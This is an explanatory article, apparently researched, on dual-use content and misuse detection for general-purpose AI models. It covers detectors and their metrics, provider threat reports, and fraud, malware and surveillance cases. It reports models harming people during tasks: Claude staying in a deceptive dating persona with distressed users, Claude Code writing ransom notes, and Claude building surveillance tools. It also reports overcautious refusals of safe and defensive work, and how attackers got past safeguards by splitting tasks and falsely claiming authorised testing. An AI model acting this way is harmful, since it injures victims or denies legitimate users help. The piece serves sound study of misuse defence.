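# Dual-use content and misuse detection for general-purpose AI models

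## What dual-use content and misuse detection are

Dual-use content is text, code or advice that can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce a lot of it, because the same model drafts letters, holds conversations and writes software for anyone with an account. Most users want ordinary help, but a few want to defraud someone or break into a computer, and their requests often look much like everyone else's. Each provider (the company that runs a model) publishes a usage policy that sets out what people may use the model for. Misuse is use for a purpose the policy forbids. Misuse detection is the work of finding it, done partly by software that scores requests and answers and partly by people who examine suspicious accounts.

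The term "dual use" comes from export control. The European Union passed its first laws on dual-use exports in 1994, according to SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm. EU law still defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses, including software. In biology, a 2004 report by the US National Research Council instead applied the term to research whose results someone could divert to threaten public health or national security, according to *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023). *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) brought the term to AI and broadened it to cover beneficial and harmful ends in general. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) noted that there was still no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability.

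Grinbaum and Adomaitis object to the broadest sense of "dual use" because it covers kitchen knives. They suggest reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. That test is sensible for a legislator deciding which technologies to control, but it helps a provider less, because the provider has already released the technology and must decide which uses to stop. A single deceptive letter is also only about as dangerous as a knife, and the harm becomes large-scale when a model writes many of them.

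### Where the harm can lie

A request to an AI model can be harmful because of the task, the material that goes into or comes out of it, or the purpose the result will serve. Suppose someone asks a model for a polite notice telling customers that a payment has failed and that they should confirm their details. The task is routine business writing and the text is ordinary, so any harm lies in the purpose. The company that the customers pay could send the notice legitimately, but someone impersonating that company could use the same text to commit fraud.

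Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, distinguish harmful tasks from harmful material. A harmful task violates the usage policy whatever the user attaches to it, but a user can also attach harmful material, such as a weapons manual, to a harmless task like "Translate this document". The researchers collected 1,357 passages that violated OpenAI's usage policy and combined them with nine harmless tasks, such as translating, polishing and summarising. They tested nine models on these combinations, and the models often went ahead with the task. A detector that checked only the instruction would have allowed all of these requests.

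Model output can be harmful to different degrees. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) contains 430 test tasks about software vulnerabilities, each with three stages: explain the flaw, demonstrate that it is real, and turn it into a working attack. The explanation counts as safe and the working attack as risky. The demonstrations fall in between, so three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4 according to how little work it would leave for an attacker. Such material can be hard to judge even when it is visible. The experts had detailed guidelines and could see the whole task, yet pairs of them gave the same score in 52.5% of cases and agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky in 82.4%.

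A model can read the task and the material in a request, but not the purpose unless the user reveals it. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of purpose with 115 sets of prompts, each of which presents one underlying task in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. A model should help fully with the benign version, hold something back on the ambiguous one and give the malicious one nothing that would advance the harm. The design works because the researchers wrote the purpose into the wording. Real users don't have to state their purpose, and those with something to hide can leave it out or lie.

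Models can also make the opposite mistake and refuse legitimate requests. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Saebo and colleagues report that Hugging Face then found that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, and switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Export control deals with the same gap by requiring a declaration. An exporter who applies for a licence must tell the authorities who will use the item and for what, according to *Dual use export controls*, EUR-Lex's summary of the EU regulation. Chatbot users make no such declaration with an ordinary request, although some providers now offer verified access, which allows wider use by people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

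### One request through a deployed model

The first safeguard that applies to the request for a payment notice is the model's own training. Providers train their models to refuse some requests and to answer others only in part. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which mainly concerns violence, describes allowing factual or historical discussion while leaving out operational detail. Partial answers can be hard to get right. Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers to a risky question were often still unsafe, but answers that first recast the question as a safer task were unsafe much less often. At this stage the model has only the conversation and any instructions the provider has added, so it will probably write the payment notice.

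Providers can also train a model to be stricter with users they already suspect. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026) for that model. But some users can still get around refusal training. In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason for adding separate detectors.

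These detectors run alongside the model and differ in their inputs. An input classifier scores the request. An exchange classifier scores the request and answer together, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the internal numbers the model computes while processing the text. Much of the interest in probes is due to cost. Screening every exchange with a second model of similar ability could double the bill, as Kramár and colleagues point out, whereas a probe reuses numbers the first model has already computed. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each detecting a particular kind of harm.

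All of these detectors work from the conversation, where the payment notice is an ordinary business letter. Misuse is no easier to detect in requests for code. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test domain partly because harmful prompts in that domain closely resemble common defensive requests and somewhat resemble the even more common requests for programming help.

A review of the whole account covers many conversations and sometimes outside evidence. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate. For example, one payment notice means little, but an account that writes them in the names of many unrelated companies deserves a closer look. At OpenAI, trained staff assess flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and patterns over time, because the company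 acknowledges that automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent. Anthropic also uses leads from partner organisations and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Account review gives a provider its best chance of learning the user's purpose, since a victim's complaint or a known fraudulent website can establish it when the text alone cannot.

The provider then responds, with no more information than the flag or finding contains. Anthropic's options include adding instructions that steer the model's answer, stopping the answer, warning the user and closing the account. OpenAI also looks for other accounts belonging to a person it has banned, and notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. Both companies let banned users appeal, and the appeal may well be the first time anyone at the provider hears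 the user's explanation of what the text was for.

### How to measure a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and the provider picks a threshold above which the detector raises a flag. Suppose 10 out of 100 requests are misuse, so the base rate, the share of all traffic that is misuse, is 10%. The detector flags 8 of the 10 harmful requests and 9 of the 90 harmless ones.

| Measure | Question it answers | In the example |
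|---|---|---|
| Recall | What share of the harmful requests did the detector flag? | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | What share of the harmless requests did it flag? | 9 of 90, or 10% |
| Precision | What share of the flagged requests were harmful? | 8 of 17, or 47% |

So even if a detector catches 80% of the misuse and wrongly flags only 10% of the rest, most of its flags are wrong. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision falls further as misuse gets rarer.

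Moving the threshold trades one error for another. A stricter setting might flag only 5 of the harmful requests and 1 of the harmless ones. Precision would rise to 5 in 6, but the detector would now miss half the misuse. The right setting depends on how bad each error is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in traffic unrelated to cybersecurity. Another provider could weight the errors differently and honestly report different figures for an equally good detector.

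All these measures also depend on knowing which requests were harmful. In a test set, an annotator or another model usually decides this by reading the same text as the detector. When the harm depends on the user's purpose, the label is a guess unless the researchers built that purpose into the example. High recall on a test set therefore means that the detector finds most of what the labellers recognised as misuse, which may be much less than all the misuse present.

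### The public evidence

Much of what the public knows about real misuse comes from threat reports, in which providers describe misuse that they found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and ranges from espionage to a network of fake dating apps. The company says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Such reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens and of how an operation worked, but they cannot show how common that misuse is. They also omit misuse the provider didn't notice, and they may cover only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that operations seldom stay on one platform and sometimes use several companies' models.

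Anthropic has published larger numbers, but they can't be used to calculate a base rate of misuse because they come without the total traffic or an estimate of undetected misuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. The grounds for a ban include breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries, and the total isn't broken down by kind of misuse, so it doesn't show how many cases involved fraud or malware. The same page reports 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, but these don't give a false-positive rate because they exclude wrongly banned users who never appealed. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity, which it describes as a subset.

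Technical papers describe the detectors in more detail, but the company is usually testing its own system on data it selected. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which draws on interviews with practitioners, recommends treating AI companies as interested parties and reading their safety disclosures accordingly, even when the information is accurate. That seems right, but the papers are still useful and can include unfavorable results. Kramár and colleagues, for example, report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector. The bigger problem is that few companies publish this kind of information. Of the 13 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed evaluations of how well their safeguards work, and none disclosed safeguards in a form that outsiders could reproduce.

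Independent measurements are fewer, and most concern how models answer. Saebo and colleagues tested ten models. Five of the seven closed models, which people can use only through a provider, refused every unsafe request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. Uppaal and colleagues scored twenty models on helpfulness, giving credit only for safe answers, and the best reached 0.56 out of 1. High scores are hard to reach on this scale because a malicious prompt leaves little room for safe help. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the twenty models tested.

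Outsiders can also test detectors that companies offer to the public. Chu and colleagues ran several on 600 model responses that people had labelled by hand. OpenAI's moderation classifier and the later versions of Llama Guard, Meta's downloadable classifier, judged about 80% correctly. That figure combines missed harm and false alarms, so neither recall nor the false-positive rate can be calculated from it. Account review is harder to test, because a researcher with an ordinary account can send prompts and read the answers but cannot see which users the provider has flagged or should have flagged.

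## How ordinary drafting serves fraud

Fraud is deception for gain, usually of money. Some fraudulent messages contain threats and bad spelling, but many are as polite and correct as an ordinary business letter. Such a letter may be fraudulent because the sender isn't the person named or makes a false claim, such as that the recipient owes a debt. The recipient may also lack information that would change their mind, or the money may go to someone with no right to it. A reader can seldom check any of this from the letter alone, and usually the AI model that drafted it can't either.

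### One reminder, four senders

Suppose a customer receives a short reminder that an invoice is overdue, with the amount and a bank account number. The wording could be the same whether the reminder is genuine or fraudulent.

| Who sends it | Why | What the customer doesn't know | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | The customer owes money | Nothing that matters | No |
| An impostor using the supplier's name | To divert the payment | The account belongs to someone else | Yes |
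| A real company that did no work | To collect an invented debt | There is nothing to pay | Yes |
| The customer's own employer | To train staff to spot fraud | The reminder is a test | No |

The customer could find out by phoning the supplier or checking old orders, but the model usually can't do either. The staff test is harder still, because the sender's name is false and the recipient is deceived, yet the employer has approved the exercise and nobody loses money. Even detecting the false name would not show whether the request came from a thief or a training department.

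Heiding and Lermen (2025) make the same point about received email in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, noting that malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form. They prefer cryptographic checks of who sent a message. Such checks would expose an impostor but not a real company that invents a debt under its own name. They also come too late for the model's provider, because the user asks for the draft before sending anything.

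In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. A meaningful share of the threat activity OpenAI finds is in this gray zone.

Content filters can detect some scams from their text but miss others. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) ran three filters on scam conversations they had generated with an AI model, 250 of each kind. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of the fake tax demands, which relied on urgency and threats, and 75.6% of the scams in which a buyer pretends to have overpaid and wants the difference back. In romance baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone for weeks before steering them towards a fake investment. Llama Guard flagged 2% of these conversations, Google's Perspective 1.6% and OpenAI's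 moderation tool 18.8%. The researchers examined the flagged romance-baiting conversations and found that the filters had reacted to harmless remarks rather than to the scam.

Perspective and OpenAI's tool mainly look for abusive speech, and they missed the tax and overpayment scams too. But even a stronger filter might not have done much better on the romance conversations, because they covered only the friendly stages, before the scammer starts to extract money. A filter that flagged them would probably also flag a lot of conversations between real friends.

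### What models add for a fraudster

Most of the scam activity OpenAI disrupted in 2025 added AI to familiar scams, according to its *Scam operations* (2025). The networks, probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, mainly wanted translations, messages and social media posts. Some also asked ChatGPT to remove punctuation that readers associate with AI writing, so style is not a dependable clue either.

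Industry insiders describe similar uses. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia, including 115 low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed in that period reported using ChatGPT daily. Routine uses included improving the tone of a draft, translating, and drafting replies from the chat so far. Students and sales teams ask for the same help. Scam operations' use of ChatGPT was clearly not rare, but the researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the interviews don't show that every operation uses it.

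Translation lets workers write to people whose language they don't speak. In romance baiting, a model's ability to write many messages and keep up long conversations may matter more than translation, because most of the labour is typing. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and gained their trust. The rest handled management, technology, money laundering and the final demand for money. A model could do much of the typing, but the researchers heard of no operation that had automated the whole scam. Insiders said cost was the main barrier, because forced labour was still cheaper than a model.

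The insiders also agreed that gangs keep the final stage for their most skilled people, who have to improvise when a victim resists. Fraudsters also need an audience, which good prose doesn't guarantee. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an influence campaign in which some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them probably made the difference. It similarly concludes that a scam's success depends heavily on how the scammers reach people. The advertising and the payments usually happen on other companies' services, so the model's provider may see only the requests for text.

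### A dating service run on AI personas

By April 2026 at least one operation had automated most of the conversation. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a China-based app studio had used Claude to build a network of more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person.

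Users of these apps swiped through profiles, about three-quarters of which were AI personas. Matches and messages used up an allowance that users paid to refill. Unlike a romance scammer, who must eventually ask for money, a persona didn't have to, because the app charged for the conversation itself.

The studio also hired people to do what Claude couldn't, such as make live video calls and follow users back on social media. Their main job was to reassure users who had begun to doubt that the service was real. A small model from another provider suggested replies, and the worker tapped one. An image-editing model produced pictures for the profiles. Each provider therefore saw only part of the operation, and the studio obscured it further by reaching Claude through resellers.

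The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. The studio told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. A companion app whose customers know they are talking to software might also want its characters to stay in role, though these instructions look damning in hindsight. The studio's apps differed because their advertising promised customers that the people were real. Anthropic found that neither the charging nor the deception was visible within any exchange. The developer documentation was more revealing because it described features that hid parts of the apps from app-store reviewers.

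Missing information doesn't explain everything that went wrong, however. Claude stayed in persona in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, the reasoning Claude generated before its answer identified harm, including in conversations where users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but Claude stayed in persona anyway. A model can respond properly to someone in distress without evidence that a dating app is fraudulent, so at least this part of the failure was avoidable.

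### Romance and recovery scams

OpenAI divides a typical scam into the first contact (the "ping"), an appeal to emotion (the "zing") and the demand for money (the "sting"). The ping often resembles advertising, and the zing resembles flirtation or salesmanship. In several of OpenAI's cases, the operators revealed more about themselves in their office work than in the messages they drafted for victims.

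In a romance scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait", operators who were very probably in Cambodia posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. They used ChatGPT to write advertisements and an AI chatbot to play a flirtatious receptionist. Human staff then took over and, with more help from ChatGPT, pressed the men to pay for a series of invented tasks. An advertisement for a dating agency is ordinary copywriting, but other requests were more revealing. One user who wanted tax advice gave his or her occupation as "scammer", and the operators asked for daily reports that listed how much they hoped to take from each target.

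OpenAI says the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Its main evidence is what the operators typed, which suggests they were targeting hundreds of people at once and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify those figures. Staff who report to a demanding boss have reasons to exaggerate, so the operation may have been less successful than the figures suggest.

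Another group, which OpenAI called "False Witness", invented at least six law firms and offered to recover money for victims of earlier scams. It also impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's complaint centre. The group most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from its targets, sometimes in the style of a lawyer. A real law firm with foreign clients could easily make the same requests. Some accounts also asked for fake lawyer registration records and membership cards. Those requests are more obviously suspicious, but a provider that looked only at the translations would have little evidence of fraud.

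The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 10,516 complaints about recovery scams to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. The losses may include money that people lost in the original scam, so the fake recovery services probably took less.

The networks in OpenAI's October 2025 report mostly sold fake investments. One of them invited people into chat groups where an "expert" and several apparently enthusiastic investors discussed trading. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block, so OpenAI received one script where the victim saw several strangers talking. A script with several speakers doesn't prove fraud, since novelists and language teachers write them too. Some operators at a scam centre in Myanmar gave a clearer sign of fraud by asking ChatGPT about the criminal penalties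 for online scams. The centre also used ChatGPT to draw up schedules and allocate desks and dormitory places.

ChatGPT also helps people avoid scams. OpenAI says that people use it for this millions of times a month, and estimated in October 2025 that they used it to identify scams "up to three times more often" than others used it to commit them. OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted. It could have missed scammers whose requests looked like ordinary translation, which would make the ratio too favorable. The ratio also doesn't account for how many people each use affects. Someone who checks a suspicious message may protect one person, while a scammer can send one translated message to thousands. If OpenAI's two figures cover the same uses, people would be using ChatGPT for scams at least hundreds of thousands of times a month.

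### How people respond to AI-written messages

Recent experiments on whether AI-written messages deceive people measure different things. After a 2024 human-subject study by Heiding and other colleagues, Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Phishing emails imitate a trustworthy sender to get a click, a password or a payment. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. The researchers describe these people as compromised, but the link led only to a page that explained the study. The true risk could be higher, because the volunteers had agreed to join a study about email and may have been more careful than usual.

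The study included no human-written emails for comparison, but *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) gives a rough baseline from before ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2020, 19,341 employees received 192,840 simulated phishing emails and clicked in 12.47% of cases. Only 2.99% of the simulations that also asked for login details resulted in someone entering them, so a click is a generous measure of success.

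The 12.47% can't be compared directly with the older volunteers' 11%, because it is a share of emails and theirs is a share of people. Counted by email, the volunteers clicked on 12 of 268, or 4.5%. The two groups and their emails are too different to show that AI-written phishing works less well. The 11% is also not enough to show that AI made the emails more effective.

In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of people rated AI-written emails and another rated samples of real phishing. The AI-written emails seemed more realistic and less suspicious. But spear phishing targets a particular person, and the AI-written emails drew on public social media data, so personal detail may explain the difference as much as writing quality does.

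*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) focuses on that detail. Each participant judged AI-written messages with four increasing levels of information about a workplace, then chose whether to open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. The participants knew the messages were simulated, so their choices show what they expect they would do, which may differ from what they would do on a busy workday.

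Gressel and colleagues tested a longer relationship. For a week, 22 people exchanged text messages with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded ten people (46%) and the human partner persuaded four (18%). Participants also gave the AI partner higher trust scores.

The sample was small, and ten of the 32 participants dropped out. The human partners came from a university and had six hours of training, so they may have been less persuasive than experienced scammers. The two partners also recommended different apps, and installing an app is a much smaller step than investing one's savings. Still, the participants sent most of their messages to the AI partner, and one called it "a very good listener". Part of its advantage may have been that it was always available.

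### Reported losses

Official statistics link only a small part of fraud losses to AI, but they depend on what victims noticed. People reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, of which $893 million, or about 4%, came from complaints that mentioned AI. The share varies by type of fraud. Hardly any of the reported losses from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments, are linked to AI.

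| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

Many victims of investment scams may well not realise how far AI might be involved, since they can't easily tell who or what wrote a friendly message. The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related and total investment losses demonstrates this, but scams that involved no AI would produce the same gap.

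The AI label can also mislead in the other direction, because it covers cloned voices and fake videos as well as text, and a complaint's whole loss counts as AI-related even if AI played a minor part. People aged 60 and over made 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses. The FBI did not record AI involvement as a category in 2023 or 2024, so its figures can't yet show whether AI-related fraud is growing.

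## How ordinary coding serves malware and intrusion

Malware is software that works against the person whose computer it runs on, and an intrusion is entry into a computer or network without the owner's permission. A model can recognise some harmful requests at once, such as one for a program that steals passwords, and usually refuses them. Requests for the smaller pieces of code used in malware and intrusions are harder to judge, because most of those pieces are also used in ordinary software.

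### Ordinary functions

| Function | Legitimate use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Remote administration | A technician repairs an employee's computer | An intruder controls a stranger's computer |
| File handling | A company backs up its documents | A thief copies them |
| Encryption | A hospital protects its patient records | An extortionist locks the records and sells the key |
| Web forms | A bank's customers log in | An imitation of the bank's site collects their passwords |

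The function works the same way in harmless and harmful uses. In the harmful ones, the owner of the computer or data hasn't agreed to the use, or doesn't know who will receive the password.

Some functions are more suspicious than others. Few legitimate programs need to evade security software, for example. But disguised code isn't always a bad sign, since companies also disguise their code to stop competitors from copying it.

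OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used ChatGPT. The model refused direct requests for malicious programs, so the developer mostly asked for separate pieces of code, which OpenAI calls "not inherently malicious" and believes the developer assembled elsewhere. The pattern of work was stronger evidence of misuse, because the developer kept returning to the same code across several conversations.

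A cluster of Korean-language accounts was harder to interpret. Each account seemed to work on only one task, such as adapting a browser extension for Apple's app store or setting up a private network. OpenAI connected the accounts to hacking partly because their activity overlapped with what another company's research had described about attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had written the malware in those attacks.

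Code can be what it appears to be and still serve a deception. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep programming jobs at technology companies under false identities, in order to evade sanctions. Building the visible parts of websites made up 61% of their activity, and preparing for job interviews another 10%. Their work satisfied their employers, but they hid who was doing it and where the salary went, which no examination of the code would have revealed.

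### Permission and target

Companies hire security testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. A tester and a criminal may run the same program against the same kind of system, but the tester has a contract that names the systems and sets limits. The program may contain its target's address, but that doesn't show whether the owner has agreed to the test.

A criminal can falsely claim to have a contract for security testing. In another case from the 2025 report, an extortionist used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations. The extortionist's standing instructions to Claude described the work as authorised security testing for companies with support contracts. Authorised testing might explain a search for weaknesses, but Claude also studied the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom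 notes, and no testing contract would call for either. By then the claim of permission should no longer have been convincing, even if it was believable at the start.

Attackers can claim expertise just as easily. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that attackers often tell the company's Gemini models to act as security experts. In one case, attackers said they were auditing the software of a network device. Google knew from investigating them that the story was false, but a real auditor might have written the same request.

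Even the target can look innocent for part of an operation. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Hunan, that used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. The group tested its attacks on lab copies, as a legitimate researcher would. Separately, it tried to break into the same kinds of equipment at several government organisations. A reviewer who saw only the lab work would have learned little about the group's plans, especially as two of its members were computing students and one had been an intern at a security company.

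### Harmless tasks in an Iranian malware project

The same report describes an Iranian developer who used free Claude accounts to build malware and web pages that delivered it and collected passwords. The developer targeted people inside Iran, and some of the pages were disguised as tools for getting around censorship or as a Farsi news service. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious. But Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the developer divided the project into small web-development tasks, each harmless by itself, and spread them over later sessions.

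The high refusal rate covers only direct requests, which were the easiest to recognise. Anthropic gives no matching rate for the small tasks, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the gap between the two was. A refusal rate would also be a poor measure of success for those tasks, because refusing most requests for simple web pages would have stopped many honest developers along with this one.

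Still, some of what Claude wrote for the project looked suspicious, including imitation login windows and a program that recorded what people typed. Security trainers and parents use similar software, so these could have had a legitimate purpose, but a model could reasonably have asked what it was. The case therefore seems to involve both missing context and some failures to act on suspicious material.

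Anthropic found that the developer used Claude to build and test the tools rather than to run live attacks, so the case provides limited evidence about victims.

### Surveillance software in Iran and Mali

Surveillance software raises a further difficulty because the customer may be a government that considers the work legal. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units it links to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards did not stop many of the requests for surveillance software.

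Much of that software looked ordinary. Claude built a web interface for a system that kept a file on each person, as courts, clinics and welfare offices do. The other unit used Claude to build a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users.

Claude may well have had evidence beyond the form of the requests, however. It worked from the Iranian system's source code, and the system's file on each person had a place for their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, as well as a tab for "action". Claude also did work close to the profiling it refused when someone asked for it outright. One unit used it to analyse 155,216 tweets, and the analysis named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

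In Mali, a consultant who was probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. Such software can be lawful, since many countries allow telephone interception with a court order. But one part of the platform produced an intelligence report on any phone number, and the consultant had its warrant requirement removed, which left unusually direct evidence in the code about whether the surveillance was permitted. Even without information about the customer, a model can recognize that this change removes a legal protection.

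Anthropic closed the consultant's account, but the agency runs the finished platform on its own computers with other AI models, so the ban stopped only further development. A safeguard that takes effect late can still protect people from a scam that depends on daily messages, but it does much less about software the customer has already installed.

### Ransomware from an inexperienced seller

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment for the key. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a seller in the United Kingdom who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it in packages for $400 to $1,200. The seller described the packages as for education and research only, but advertised them on criminal forums from at least January of that year.

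Anthropic says the seller had limited technical skill and seemed unable to write the encryption or fix complex problems without Claude. If so, this is a clear example of a model giving someone an ability they lacked. But there is better evidence that the seller relied on Claude than that they lacked the skill to do the work themselves, because the evidence comes from their requests, and people also ask for help with work they could do alone. In the same report, a Russian-speaking developer with a strong knowledge of Windows also relied heavily on Claude to write malware.

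The amount of harm is also unclear. Anthropic judged the ransomware capable but does not report how many buyers or victims it had. The Russian-speaking developer's case has firmer outside evidence, because samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service that scans files for malware, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Submissions from three countries suggested that someone might already be using the malware.

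### How much models add to attackers' abilities

OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn different conclusions from their investigations. In October 2025, OpenAI said that the attackers it had banned were adding AI to existing methods. It found no new tactics and no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities. For example, a group of Chinese-language operators mainly wanted to write phishing emails and debug code faster. OpenAI considered them competent but unsophisticated, and they left implausible contact details in their emails.

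In September 2026, Anthropic said that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state groups and individuals. One of its main examples is a politically motivated, French-speaking hacker who worked alone against European political parties, media and think tanks. The hacker pursued 42 targets and broke into at least 14. Anthropic argues that campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

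OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic also says that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. It argues that attacks now need fewer people, because models can do much of the searching, programming and data processing that once took a team. OpenAI asked whether attackers could do something new, while Anthropic asked how much one attacker could do. An attack that uses only old methods but reaches ten times as many victims would support both positions.

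The reports are also eleven months apart, and attackers changed how they used models in that time. The Russian-speaking developer in OpenAI's report used ChatGPT to write code but not to run it. In most of the operations that Anthropic described in 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. But the gap can't fully explain the disagreement, because Anthropic had already said in August 2025 that AI let people with few technical skills commit sophisticated crimes. The companies had investigated different people, and Anthropic's extortionist had used Claude inside victims' networks.

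Neither company has the comparison needed to establish how much its model helped attackers. OpenAI's standard was whether the attackers could have got the same help from public sources. Public information can still take months to find, understand and combine, so OpenAI would have to show that these attackers could have managed without ChatGPT in a similar time. Anthropic would have to show what the attackers in its cases could do without Claude. It infers the difference mostly from the speed and size of their campaigns, which don't show how skilled they already were. Its notable cases are also a poor guide to the average attacker.

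Google's reports add evidence both from use of its own models and from break-ins it investigates for clients. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, a month after OpenAI's report, said that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were now using malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. But the February 2026 edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), again emphasised productivity gains in research, deception and malware development, so the two uses evidently existed side by side.

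A stronger challenge to OpenAI's conclusion came in May 2026, when Google reported the first case it knew of in which criminals had probably used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They planned to use it on a large scale, but Google alerted the maker and may have prevented the attack. If AI did find the flaw, it gave the criminals information that no public source could have supplied.

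Google had high confidence that AI helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The published evidence is mainly stylistic, such as textbook formatting and an invented severity score, and it better supports the claim that a model wrote the code than the claim that a model found the flaw. The exploit also required the attacker to already have a valid password. In the same edition, Google says attackers most often use models as ordinary users do, for research and troubleshooting.

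Later evidence favours Anthropic's view on scale. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that Google's researchers found one criminal had planned, built and run a campaign to steal passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. The campaign compromised thousands of credentials, at a pace that Google associates with larger groups. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) draws much the same conclusion as Anthropic from Google's September 2026 findings. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in November Google described an attack system that exploited known flaws without human input.

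Microsoft takes a position between the two. Its March 2026 report said people still controlled the targets, the aims and the decision to deploy an attack, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage*. It described AI as a force multiplier, which lets the same people do more. In its later *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) says AI is lowering the cost of sophisticated capabilities and allowing attackers to act more autonomously. Google and Microsoft both sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the individual cases are still useful evidence.

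The reports are good evidence that models now let fewer people carry out more attacks, but they don't show that a beginner can match a state. Anthropic says that people still choose the targets and decide how to make money from the results, and that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases. Its study of 832 banned accounts found that the ability to coordinate AI, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. If so, models may have changed which skill matters most without making attackers equally capable.

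### The same skills in defence

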